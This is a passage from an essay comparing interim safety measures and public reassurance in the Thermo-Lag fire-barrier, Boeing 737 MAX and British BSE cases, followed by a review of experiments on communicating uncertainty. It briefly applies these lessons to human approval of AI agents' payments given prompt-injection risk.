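The NRC's inspector general investigated how the agency had come to accept Thermo-Lag and, according to GAO, found that the NRC and plant owners had accepted test results that later turned out to be falsified. The trade magazine ENR summarised the finding in the headline *NRC criticized for cool response to hot fire-barrier issue*.

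Murley agreed with the inspector general's technical and programmatic findings. He acknowledged "shallow reviews" of the barriers, poor follow-up when signs of trouble appeared, and weak involvement by managers. The admission was unusually direct for an official whose own office was at fault, but he made it in an internal memo, not in public.

Asking who had done the tests would have revealed a warning sign. According to *EA-95-009* (Travers, 1999), the order in which the NRC fined TSI $900,000, TSI wrote the test reports itself and issued them on the stationery of Industrial Testing Laboratories, which TSI had described as an independent company that tested the barrier. A representative of the laboratory watched the data being collected and checked furnace temperatures, but the laboratory had no part in building or approving the barriers under test. When the NRC asked in October 1991 how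 independent the laboratory was, TSI's president, Rubin Feldman, replied, "It was as independent as you can make it." NRC inspectors visited TSI two months later and discovered who had written the reports.

TSI denied all nine violations, but the NRC pointed out that the denial did not address the details. A jury had acquitted the company and Feldman of criminal charges in 1995. Whatever TSI intended, the NRC could have made that visit in the early 1980s, before the barrier was in more than 80 reactors.

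### Eight years of repairs

Each owner was to continue the fire watches, an interim measure, until it could show by testing that its barriers worked. There was no deadline for this, and some owners took a long time.

By May 1997, nearly five years after the bulletin, owners had finished the work at 44 reactors, or just over half. Callan (1997), in *Semiannual Status Report on the Fire Protection Task Action Plan*, listed the dates that the rest had promised:

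| Planned completion | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Already complete | 44 |
| 1997 | 16 |
| 1998 | 9 |
| 1999 | 9 |
| 2000 | 4 |

Some owners finished the work without fitting a new barrier. The owner of one Arkansas reactor re-examined its plans for a safe shutdown and concluded that the reactor had never needed the barriers. Others moved the cables. Browns Ferry, where the 1975 fire began, replaced its only Thermo-Lag barrier with a new version of the same product that had passed tests at another plant. Some of this work took careful engineering, so a deadline of a few months would have been unrealistic for many plants.

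Even so, promised dates slipped. The completion date for repairs at the Beaver Valley 2 reactor in Pennsylvania moved from 1996 to August 1997. The campaign group NIRS (1996), which opposes nuclear power, complained in October 1996 that the barriers were still in 46 plants.

The NRC began to make the dates binding in 1998. In May it ordered the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to finish repairs before October 1999. The NRC (1998) explained that some schedules might be "either too tenuous or too protracted", and that all owners with Thermo-Lag had fire watches around the clock. The owner of Susquehanna, another Pennsylvania plant, accepted a similar order in June, when repairs there were about 40% complete. The NRC expected about 20 other plants to receive such orders.

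An owner without a deadline may have a financial reason to delay a repair. In a hypothetical case, if the repair costs $10 million, the owner can earn 8% a year on money it has not yet spent, and a fire watch costs $500,000 a year, then each year of delay earns the owner $800,000 and costs $500,000, for a net gain of $300,000. Even an expensive and tedious interim measure therefore does not necessarily lead the owner to make the repair sooner.

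The NRC still did not set a general time limit on interim measures. In 2008 GAO found that plants were using them for years at a time. One had kept fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals. NRC inspectors had also reported that some plants relied too heavily on hourly patrols. GAO recommended that the NRC deal with the problem. The NRC (2008) replied that long use of interim measures was "not ideal" but raised no safety concern, again because of defence in depth. GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented.

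The record of fires partly supports the NRC. Plants reported 125 fires between 1995 and 2007, and NRC officials said that none had damaged a reactor's ability to shut down safely. But many of these fires were in places unrelated to shutdown, so they did not test the barriers or the patrols.

### The 737 MAX: an instruction without a name

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee traced the accident partly to flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

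Boeing had fitted the MAX with larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It was meant to act only in unusual manoeuvres, but it measured the nose's angle with a single sensor. On the Lion Air flight that sensor was wrong by about 21 degrees. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots used their electric controls to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times before the pilots lost control.

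A different crew had faced the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. An extra pilot in the cockpit helped them switch off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and they landed safely.

On 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive telling airlines to add instructions to the flight manual within three days. If the stabiliser moved without a command and certain other signs appeared, such as disagreeing speed readings or a shaking control column, pilots were to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. They could first use the electric controls to relieve the force on the column, but then had to turn off two cutout switches, leave them off for the rest of the flight, and adjust the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

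In its directive, the FAA said that a faulty sensor could cause repeated nose-down movements and that the aircraft might hit the ground, but it did not mention MCAS. Most pilots had never heard of the system, because the FAA had agreed in 2016 to Boeing's request to leave it out of their manuals. Boeing named it in a message to airlines three days after the directive.

The directive did contain efficacy information, meaning that it told pilots what they could do and that it would help. But an explanation of MCAS would also have helped them. A runaway stabiliser normally keeps moving, whereas MCAS moved it, stopped and started again, so the fault did not look like the one in their training. MCAS also worked only with the wing flaps retracted, so extending them would stop it, but a pilot who had not been told about the system had no way to work this out.

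### Fifteen more crashes

Within weeks of the Lion Air accident, the FAA estimated that there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing never changed the software. The public learned of this estimate only in December 2019, when the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure released it. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA had assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would follow the directive and react correctly within ten seconds.

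The FAA wanted new software because it did not consider the long-term risk acceptable. It let the aircraft keep flying because it expected the fix to arrive soon enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told senators in July 2019 that the agency's risk assessment had shown there was sufficient time.

A rough calculation shows how a regulator could believe this. If the fleet eventually averaged 4,000 aircraft for 30 years, it would accumulate 120,000 aircraft-years, and fifteen crashes would be one per 8,000 aircraft-years. Only about 350 of the aircraft were flying in the winter of 2018, so they would accumulate about 146 aircraft-years in the five months to April 2019. The chance of another crash in those months would be about 2%.

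The result depends almost entirely on how well the interim measure works. If 25 crews in 100 failed to react correctly, instead of one, the risk would be 25 times as high and the chance of a crash within five months would be about 37%. The FAA had little evidence for the figure of one in 100. Before the directive, two crews had faced this fault, and one had crashed. The House committee also found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had called the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reported in September 2019 that Boeing's original safety assessment had not tested how pilots would cope with all the alarms that a faulty sensor sets off.

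### After the second crash

On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. Ethiopian investigators found that a faulty sensor reading had again triggered MCAS. The pilots used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, as the FAA had instructed, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American investigators later objected that the Ethiopian report paid too little attention to the crew's mistakes, including leaving the engines at take-off power. Even if the objection is fair, the FAA's measure was supposed to work for ordinary pilots in a frightening situation.

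On 11 March the FAA told other countries' regulators that it had no data from which to conclude whether the accidents were similar. It also said it expected to require the software changes by April, which seems to be the first date it gave the public. The FAA had labelled the directive an interim action but had set no end date for it.

On 12 March, after China, the European Union and others had grounded the aircraft, the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, said that the agency's review so far showed "no systemic performance issues" and no basis for grounding it. The FAA may have meant that data from other flights had revealed no pattern. But it already knew that the design needed to change, and it had estimated how many people might die without the change. Elwell's statement falsely reassured passengers who relied on it, much as British consumers had been falsely reassured about beef.

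The FAA grounded the aircraft the next day, citing satellite data and evidence from the crash site that linked the two accidents. The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2023 that some FAA engineers had wanted to ground it earlier, but officials had preferred to wait for better data. One engineer had made a preliminary estimate that the chance of another accident within 60 days was more than 25%.

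The repair took 20 months. In November 2020 the FAA let the aircraft fly again with software that compares two sensors, acts only once each time the sensors show the nose too high, and cannot overpower the pilots. The FAA also required new training. In its final report, published in September 2020, the House committee blamed faulty assumptions and a lack of openness at Boeing, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had gambled with the public's safety after the first crash.

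### Comparing the interim measures

| | Thermo-Lag fire watches | 737 MAX pilot instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Had anybody shown that it worked? | No, though plants had used watches before, with some lapses | No, the FAA assumed that nearly all crews would react correctly |
| Did the people relying on it know why? | Plant owners did, in detail | Pilots knew of the fault, but the FAA did not name the system |
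| Did it have a deadline? | No, until the NRC's orders of 1998 | No, and the FAA published a target only after the second crash |

The NRC's fire watches lasted far longer than the FAA's instructions, and no disaster followed, but this does not prove that the NRC had the better interim measure. An untested interim measure is much riskier when there is no other protection if it fails. A reactor was in danger only if a fire started in the wrong place, spread past the detectors and sprinklers, and then got through the barrier. On the 737 MAX, one bad sensor was enough to leave the pilots as the only remaining protection.

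A regulator that can't test a measure before relying on it can at least test it soon afterwards. The NRC could have released harmless smoke at random times and recorded how long the patrol took to notice. The FAA could have put ordinary airline crews in a simulator that reproduced the sensor fault and all the alarms it set off, and counted how many recovered. If even three crews in 20 had failed, it would have been very hard to defend the assumption that only one in 100 would.

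Companies that have an employee approve each payment an AI agent proposes, because nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, already have something like a fire watch. They can test the employee by slipping in payments that should be refused. A repair deadline makes less sense, since the NCSC suspects that prompt injection will never be completely fixed. The company can still set a date on which it must decide, based on the test results, whether the agent should keep its access to the bank account.

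## BSE in Britain: reassurance while the safeguard was failing

The FAA stopped reassuring the public about the 737 MAX within a day, but British ministers and chief medical officers told the public for almost six years that beef was safe. In the last of those years, government vets found that many slaughterhouses were not applying the main safeguard properly.

BSE (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or "mad cow disease") is a fatal brain disease of cattle that British vets identified in 1986. It spread mainly through feed made from the remains of other cattle, and Britain confirmed more than 180,000 cases. People who eat infected tissue can develop variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), which destroys the brain and has no cure.

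Cooking doesn't reliably destroy the agent that causes BSE, and an infected cow looks healthy for years, so keeping sick animals out of food isn't enough. Most of the infection is in the brain and spinal cord, so in November 1989 the government banned these and several other tissues, known as specified bovine offal, from human food. Slaughterhouse workers had to cut them out, stain them and store them separately.

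Much depended on this work. Roy Anderson's team at Oxford estimated in 1996 that about 283,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply in the six years after the ban, nearly all of them before they showed symptoms.

### The condition missing from "beef is safe"

In May 1990, after vets diagnosed a disease similar to BSE in a pet cat, the chief medical officer announced that everyone could eat beef safely. The agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of the cameras. In February 1994 the Welsh secretary, John Redwood, told Parliament that beef "can be safely eaten by anyone", including children and hospital patients. An opposition MP read his answer back to the government two years later (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1996). In December 1995 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, said on television that there was "no conceivable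 risk".

Officials had two reasons for believing this. They thought BSE probably couldn't infect people, and that if it could, the ban would keep the dangerous tissues out of food. The second reason holds only if workers in hundreds of slaughterhouses remove those tissues from every animal. The accurate claim was therefore that beef was safe if slaughterhouses carried out the ban, but the public usually heard only that beef was safe.

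The more effective a safeguard is on paper, the more it matters if the condition is left out. Suppose, for illustration, that the banned tissues hold 99% of the infection in a carcass. If workers remove all of them, 1% of the infection remains. If workers miss 1% of the banned tissue, almost 2% remains, nearly twice as much. If they miss 10%, nearly 11% remains.

Until December 1995, cheap burgers and pies could contain meat that machines had stripped from cattle backbones, where scraps of spinal cord were most likely to be left. A shopper who knew that beef's safety depended on enforcement, and worried that enforcement was poor, could have avoided these products and gone on eating steak.

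Ministers also often said that there was no evidence that BSE could infect people. This was true, but in 1990 it gave people little reason to think beef was safe. If vCJD takes ten years or more to develop, people infected in the mid-1980s would not have fallen ill until at least the mid-1990s, so doctors would have seen no cases in 1990 even if beef was dangerous.

### What the vets found in 1995

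In April 1995 a national Meat Hygiene Service took over slaughterhouse inspection from local councils. The agriculture ministry's State Veterinary Service then made unannounced visits to check whether slaughterhouses were handling the banned offal correctly. Lord Lucas, a government spokesman, gave the House of Lords the results for September and October in a written answer (Hansard), and the results for November and December in January 1996 (Hansard (1996)).

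| Month in 1995 | Slaughterhouses visited | Visits that found failings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 193 | 92 | 48% |
| October | 153 | 52 | 34% |
| November | 365 | 44 | 12% |
| December | 272 | 17 | 6% |

Lucas said that many of the failings behind the 48% were fairly mild, such as early problems with a new stain, and the figure doesn't mean that half of all beef was contaminated. Other failings were more serious. Some slaughterhouses stored the offal so carelessly that it could get into animal feed. By 20 November vets had also found 17 cases in which workers had left pieces of spinal cord on a carcass, ranging from a centimetre to a third of the whole cord. Experiments were showing at about this time that a cow could catch BSE by eating a single gram of infected brain.

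According to Lucas, workers removed the spinal cord in all 17 cases before the carcasses left the premises. This is reassuring only about the carcasses that visiting vets examined. Ten of the cases came from the 346 visits in September and October. If vets checked 50 carcasses per visit (an invented figure, since Lucas gave none), they found cord in about one carcass in 1,700. Britain was slaughtering roughly three million cattle a year, so at that rate about 1,700 carcasses a year would have kept part of the cord, though most would have come from healthy animals. The true number could be higher, because people tend to work more carefully when an inspector is present.

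Andrew Fleetwood, a former senior government vet, later told the public inquiry of "widespread and flagrant infringement" of the rules, The Independent reported. His account is harsher than Lucas's answers or the inquiry's own conclusion, but even those milder accounts contradict the claim of "no conceivable risk".

The government responded quickly to the findings by doubling the number of unannounced visits, preparing prosecutions and summoning the slaughterhouse operators to a meeting. By the end of April 1996 the Meat Hygiene Service had investigated 22 of its own officials for failing to enforce the controls, dismissing one and formally warning 12 (Hansard (1996)). The visits in early 1996 showed that the improvement had lasted, although vets still found faults at a few sites (Hansard (1996)).

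The failure rates were never secret. Lucas even told the Lords that it was "essential" to eliminate any prospect of the offal entering human food, which comes close to stating the missing condition. But few shoppers read written answers in the House of Lords, and many more would have heard Dorrell on television. The government also lacked TSA's excuse for hiding its results, because BSE involved no attacker who could use them to find weak points.

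### Why officials reassured people

In 1989 there were reasonable scientific grounds for calm about BSE. Sheep have a similar disease called scrapie, and people had eaten sheep for more than 200 years without any sign of catching it. An expert working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. It also warned that the implications would be extremely serious if this was wrong, but ministers quoted that warning much less often.

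Officials also feared causing an irrational scare like the recent one over eggs. In December 1988 Edwina Currie, a junior health minister, had said that most of Britain's egg production was infected with salmonella. Egg sales collapsed, and she resigned within two weeks. Beef supported many more farms, and a collapse in sales could ruin farmers who had done nothing wrong. Any doubt a British minister expressed might also give other countries a reason to stop importing British beef.

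These reasons justify not telling people to give up beef, but officials should still have stated the condition. "We think the risk is very small, and we are removing the most dangerous tissues in case we are wrong" would have been just as accurate in 1990, and slaughterhouse workers would have learned from it why their job mattered.

### The announcement of 20 March 1996

On 20 March 1996, Dorrell told the House of Commons that doctors had identified ten cases of a previously unrecognised form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, all in people under 42. The government's independent advisers, the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, still saw no proof that beef could transmit BSE. But Dorrell (1996) said in the press release *CJD and Public Health* that the "most likely explanation at present" was that the patients had been exposed to BSE before the 1989 ban.

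Dorrell's statement was much better than the earlier ones. He said what the experts had found and how sure they were, and after almost six years the announcement itself included the condition on which the reassurance depended. He said the experts considered the risk from eating beef to be extremely small "on the assumption that the further measures recommended by the committee are implemented". The chief medical officer, Kenneth Calman, likewise said that the low risk depended partly on "effective enforcement of existing measures".

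The advice was weaker. Dorrell couldn't say whether children were at greater risk, because the committee would not consider that question until the weekend. Until then, parents had to decide for themselves what to cook. When an MP asked what schools and hospitals should do in the meantime, Dorrell replied that the experts recommended no change, although some local authorities had already taken beef off school menus. Calman said he would go on eating beef. Harriet Harman, for the opposition, asked whether he would feed it to his young grandchildren.

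Harman accused the government of "too much reassurance and too little action". When another MP asked about the earlier advice, Dorrell answered that officials had always recognised a link was possible and had introduced the controls for that reason (Hansard). He meant this as a defence, but it confirmed that the government had known all along that its assurances depended on the controls.

### Sales, exports and deaths

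Sales of beef products fell by about 40% almost at once, according to a later study for the government by the consultants DTZ Pieda. A week after the announcement, the European Union banned exports of British beef worldwide. The trade had been worth about £500 million a year. The EU began to relax the ban in 1998, starting with beef from Northern Ireland, and did not lift it completely until 2006. DTZ Pieda put the total loss to the British economy in the first year at between £740 million and £980 million.

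The government also banned the sale of nearly all meat from cattle over 30 months old as food, because older animals were more likely to carry a dangerous amount of infection. It paid farmers to have millions of these cattle destroyed.

By February 2001, 86 people in Britain had died of vCJD (Hansard (2001)). The total is now 178, far fewer than the thousands many scientists had feared. Deaths peaked at 28 in 2000, and the most recent was in 2016. The toll may still rise, because tests on stored appendixes suggested that about one Briton in 2,000 carries the abnormal protein. Nobody knows whether any of these carriers will fall ill.

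### What the Phillips Inquiry concluded

A new government set up a public inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips. It reported in October 2000, after two and a half years. In *The Inquiry Report*, Phillips, Bridgeman and Ferguson-Smith (2000) called the safeguards sensible but found that officials had not always introduced them in time or enforced them adequately.

The inquiry found that the government had not lied. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and were preoccupied with preventing an overreaction, but the inquiry judged their campaign of reassurance to be a mistake. Newspapers preferred stronger language. The Los Angeles Times' *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* opened with a policy of "sedation" and a government that had misled the public for years, though its next sentence said the inquiry had found no deliberate lie. Later summaries have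 been less careful. The Health Foundation's *BSE outbreak* describes "years of denial by the government and industry", which suggests that people knew the truth and hid it.

The inquiry also rejected the popular theory that the agriculture ministry had a policy of sacrificing consumers' interests to those of farmers. *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, an editorial in The Lancet, observed that the media had looked for guilty individuals, whereas the inquiry's report mostly blamed departments, committees and systems of communication.

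BSE is a more useful warning than a case of deliberate lying would be, because it shows that officials can give false assurance while believing what they say. Each official could think that the risk was remote and that somebody else was making sure the ban was enforced.

Phillips and his colleagues also found that nobody had given the people enforcing the ban a proper explanation of the possible risk to humans. An inspector who keeps hearing that beef is perfectly safe has little reason to stop a production line over a centimetre of spinal cord, so the reassurance was probably weakening the safeguard it depended on. Nobody has measured how much of the 48% failure rate this explains, and poor training, awkward rules and the change of inspectors in 1995 must account for some of it.

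### Harm from the disease and harm from the messages

A more honest statement in 1990 could not have prevented all 178 deaths, because most of the exposure happened in the 1980s. Anderson's team estimated that 446,000 infected cattle had entered the food supply before the ban, about 61% of the total by the end of 1995. Those animals' most dangerous tissues also went into food, so their share of the infection was probably much higher than 61%.

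The messages may have contributed to some of the later infections. Some people might have avoided the riskiest products if they had known of the condition, and others might have eaten tissue that a better-informed inspector would have caught. Nobody knows how many infections the messages contributed to, because doctors can't tell in which year a patient was infected.

The economic damage is also hard to divide between the disease and the reassurance. The EU would almost certainly have banned British beef once scientists linked it to a fatal human disease, however frank ministers had been. An honest warning in 1990 would also have reduced sales, just earlier. The reassurance probably added to the damage by making the news more of a shock.

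Germany offers a rough comparison. Its officials had insisted for years that German cattle were free of BSE. When a laboratory confirmed the first case in a German-born cow in November 2000, beef sales fell by roughly half and two federal ministers soon resigned. No German had caught vCJD, and none has since. Only a few cows were sick, yet sales fell at least as sharply as they had in Britain after ten people became ill. Germans had read four years of frightening news from Britain by then, so the broken assurance wasn't the only cause, but such a fall is hard to explain by the danger alone.

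### The Food Standards Agency

The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000, six months before the inquiry reported. The trade publication Just Food describes it as a response to the BSE crisis. The agriculture ministry had been responsible for both the farming industry and the safety of its products. The new agency's main task was to protect consumers, and its board made decisions at public meetings. The law also allowed it to publish its advice to ministers, so a minister who rejected that advice would have to do so publicly.

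When the inquiry's report came out, the agency's chairman, John Krebs, advised that it gave no immediate reason for new safety measures. His advice could have sounded like the old reassurance, but ministers added that he would discuss the question at the next public meeting of the agency's review of BSE controls (Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000)), where people who doubted him could hear his reasons and object to them.

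The agency's handling of the ban on older cattle shows the biggest change. By 2003 BSE had become rare, and the board advised replacing the ban with testing of each animal. Ministers agreed in principle in December 2004, on condition that the testing system worked. An independent group examined the system, the agency said in August 2005 that it was satisfied, and the ban ended that November. In the 1990s, by contrast, ministers had declared beef safe before discovering that slaughterhouses were not carrying out the ban then in force.

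When slaughterhouses later let an untested animal into the food supply, the agency announced the failure and explained that the public still had some protection because workers had removed the tissues most likely to carry infection.

Being open about a risk doesn't settle how cautious to be, however. In December 1997, before the agency existed, the government banned the sale of beef on the bone. Its advisers had published their estimate that the risk was tiny, and one of their options was to inform consumers and let them choose. Ministers, perhaps still stung by the events of 1996, chose a ban that many people thought ridiculous and some butchers openly defied.

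### Did trust recover?

Household beef purchases fell by about a sixth between 1995 and 1996, according to the government's National Food Survey, but had returned to the 1995 level by 2000. The Food Standards Agency had only just opened, so it can't have contributed much to the recovery. BSE cases in cattle had fallen steeply, older animals were no longer in the food supply, and beef had been cheap. People may also have got used to the risk without trusting officials any more than before.

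Polls of trust in politicians are even less useful. The pollster MORI found that 11% of Britons trusted government ministers to tell the truth in 1993 and 12% in 1997. General trust in ministers was already so low that BSE could have destroyed confidence in their statements about food without changing these figures.

In 2020, about three-quarters of people surveyed who knew something about the agency said they trusted it to do its job. This is good evidence that a food regulator can be open about its uncertainties and still be trusted. It doesn't show that trust recovered, because there is no equivalent figure for the agency's predecessor before March 1996. The psychologist Paul Slovic has argued that trust is lost faster than it is gained. If he is right, any recovery would probably take years, and many other things would change in that time.

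How people react to bad news from the agency is a better test. In the early 2000s it told the public that BSE might have got into British sheep, which had eaten some of the same feed as cattle. It said nobody had found the disease in the national flock, that the risk was theoretical but couldn't be ruled out, and that it was not advising people to stop eating lamb. Lamb sales did not collapse as beef sales had in 1996. The agency had an easier task than Dorrell, since no one had fallen ill from eating lamb, but it was talking to people who remembered being told, wrongly, that beef was safe.

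## Experiments on candour, trust and protective action

Lamb's steady sales do not prove that the Food Standards Agency's candour worked, because lamb differed from beef in too many ways. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of wording by giving different versions of a message to groups chosen at random. A large difference in how the groups respond is then probably due to the wording.

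### Four outcomes

An official who fears that an admission will "damage trust" could be worried about any of four things:

- trust in the speaker, such as whether people think AISI is honest and competent
- belief in the claim, such as whether they accept that the safeguards failed
- acceptance of the technology, meaning whether they use it or support it
- protective action, meaning whether they do something that reduces their risk

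A warning can raise trust in the body that issues it while lowering trust in the technology it describes. For example, a bank manager who reads the NCSC's post on prompt injection might believe it, think better of the NCSC, and stop the bank's chatbot from accessing customers' accounts.

Many of the relevant experiments are about vaccines, where people protect themselves by accepting the vaccine. When a safeguard is failing, however, relying less on a weak filter may be the best protection available. A fall in acceptance, which counts as a bad outcome in a vaccine study, may therefore be the purpose of a warning about AI.

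Researchers usually report the difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher group outscores a random member of the lower group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical.

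### Numerical ranges and vague words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, ran four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, some participants read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower". The researchers used the same kind of comparison for tigers in India, global temperature and, in a later experiment, immigration. Combining all four experiments gave these effects, compared with giving no uncertainty at all:

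| Outcome | Numerical range (*d*) | Verbal statement (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Expressing uncertainty as a range made people slightly less sure of the number and had almost no effect on their opinion of whoever produced it. Both effects were larger when the uncertainty was expressed in words. Van der Bles and colleagues suggest that a precise range makes admitting uncertainty look less like incompetence, although they did not test this explanation directly.

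When the researchers halved or doubled the range, readers did not see the number as significantly more or less uncertain. A reader who has never seen the usual margin of error for unemployment can't tell whether 71,000 either way is a lot, so readers need something to compare the range with.

The mildest hedge, adding the word "estimated", did no harm, but only because it failed to convey uncertainty. People who saw it were as sure of the number as those who saw no hedge. An official who relies on the word to disclose uncertainty will not have made most readers aware of it.

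The team also tested a live BBC News article in October 2019, with 1,531 readers. Some versions gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, and another added that it was between 3.7% and 4.1%. Readers noticed the range (*d* = 0.19), but it did not significantly change their trust in the number, the statisticians or the journalist. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) described an experiment with 10,519 people in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They found that a range around COVID-19 statistics may slightly lower trust in the number, but not in its source.

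These averages combine people who react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier American research on environmental health risks in which 25% to 49% of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8% to 20% took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A public body that publishes ranges should expect some complaints from the second group even if its overall reputation doesn't suffer.

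### Admitting a product's drawbacks

AISI and the NCSC have to give people the bad news that a product has a serious weakness. Reporting a margin of error on the unemployment rate doesn't involve bad news, so the closest experiments are those about vaccines and nuclear power.

In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) had more than 13,000 Americans and Danes read about a hypothetical vaccine. Some descriptions openly stated a drawback, such as being less effective than a flu vaccine, while others were vaguely reassuring and called the side effects "acceptable".

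Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to have it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing either, and it lowered their trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Michael Bang Petersen explains in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people feel they may be misled when communication isn't transparent.

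The usual case for reassurance is that giving up some honesty is justified if it keeps people using something good for them. In these experiments, the authorities would have gained little or nothing by being less honest. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns, in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, report that open messages reduced willingness only slightly more than vague ones. Petersen adds that when people hesitate because of a stated drawback, officials can discuss it with them. That seems right, but an experiment with one message can't show how such a discussion would end.

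Survey evidence points the same way. According to *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people said communication by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 61% felt key information had been missing. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and blaming officials is an easy answer.

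Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, rewrote persuasive official messages as balanced ones that included risks as well as benefits, uncertainties, the quality of the evidence, and corrections of likely misunderstandings. In a study of 2,928 British adults who had not yet had a COVID-19 vaccine, participants trusted the balanced and persuasive messages about equally (*d* = 0.08, not statistically significant). They were also equally willing to be vaccinated whichever type of message they read.

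In the second study, 1,034 adults read about a proposed nuclear power station. Those who saw the balanced message trusted the information (*d* = 0.17) and its producers (*d* = 0.20) a little more than those who saw the persuasive message, but supported building the station less. Kerr and colleagues did not measure support before people read the messages, so they could not tell whether the balanced message had lowered it or the persuasive one had raised it.

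A minister who wants the power station built would conclude from this that candour had failed, but an adviser whose job is to inform the decision would not. In both studies, the balanced message gained the most trust among people who were already sceptical. In the vaccine study, about 14% of participants were so favourable to vaccines that they found the persuasive message slightly more trustworthy. Officials' enthusiastic colleagues are therefore a poor test audience for a balanced warning, because they are the least likely to appreciate it.

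### Preparing people for later bad news

All these studies measured reactions to a single message, but false assurance does most of its damage later, when people learn the truth. Stedtnitz and colleagues tried to measure this later effect in a survey of 2,165 British adults in December 2020. They first gave people an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, with or without a range. Later in the survey, they reported new data at the worst end of that range.

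At first the range did not reduce willingness to have the vaccine. In one version the researchers also explained why the safety estimate was uncertain, mentioning that some side effects might emerge later. The explanation lowered perceived safety by 0.16 points on a seven-point scale.

After the disappointing news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only a single, over-optimistic figure. After the bad news about safety, the difference was in the same direction but not quite significant. One reason may be that the rise in serious side effects was small in absolute terms, from two in 10,000 to six in 10,000. Although the rate had tripled, 36% of those who had seen no range said it was as they had expected.

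Even for effectiveness, the benefit was limited, because the range did little to protect people's opinion of how effective the vaccine was. The two messages were also only a few survey questions apart, whereas the British government first gave assurances about beef six years before the announcement of 1996. Still, this is the most direct experimental evidence that early candour can soften later bad news.

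### Which kinds of uncertainty do harm

Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, reviewed 68 experiments with a total of 38,947 participants. They sorted the messages by the reason for the uncertainty:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Deficient | Nobody has studied this enough yet |
| Technical | The figure is between 7 and 15 cm |
| Scientific | This is the best current knowledge, but it may change |
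| Consensus | The experts disagree |

Most of the harm came from disagreement among experts, which never had a positive effect. Technical uncertainty had only positive effects or none.

That second finding now looks too optimistic. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, combined results from 43 articles and found that technical uncertainty slightly worsened attitudes (*d* = −0.15), about as much as expert disagreement did (*d* = −0.12). Neither affected the credibility of the message. Gustafson and Rice mainly recorded whether each experiment found a significant effect and in which direction. Small experiments can easily miss an effect of 0.15, so a review that counts significant results can miss it too. Guo and colleagues could detect it because they pooled the data.

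Researchers also measure different things. *The measurement of uncertainty in science communication* (2026) found 68 measures in 58 studies. Both reviews still suggest that the average harm is small.

Disagreement between testers is a problem for AI warnings. In July 2026, FAR.AI found no way past the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found several. A reader could easily conclude that the experts don't know whether the safeguards work. If both organisations explained that they had used different attacks from each other, the results would look more like technical uncertainty, which is a more accurate reading.

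An official can also overstate uncertainty. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced a web page stating that vaccines don't cause autism with one claiming that studies had not ruled out a link. For *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), Robert Böhm and colleagues divided 2,989 American adults into three groups, which read the old page, the new page or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that people who read the new page thought vaccines riskier, were less inclined to get them, and trusted the CDC less. The effect was similar regardless of political affiliation.

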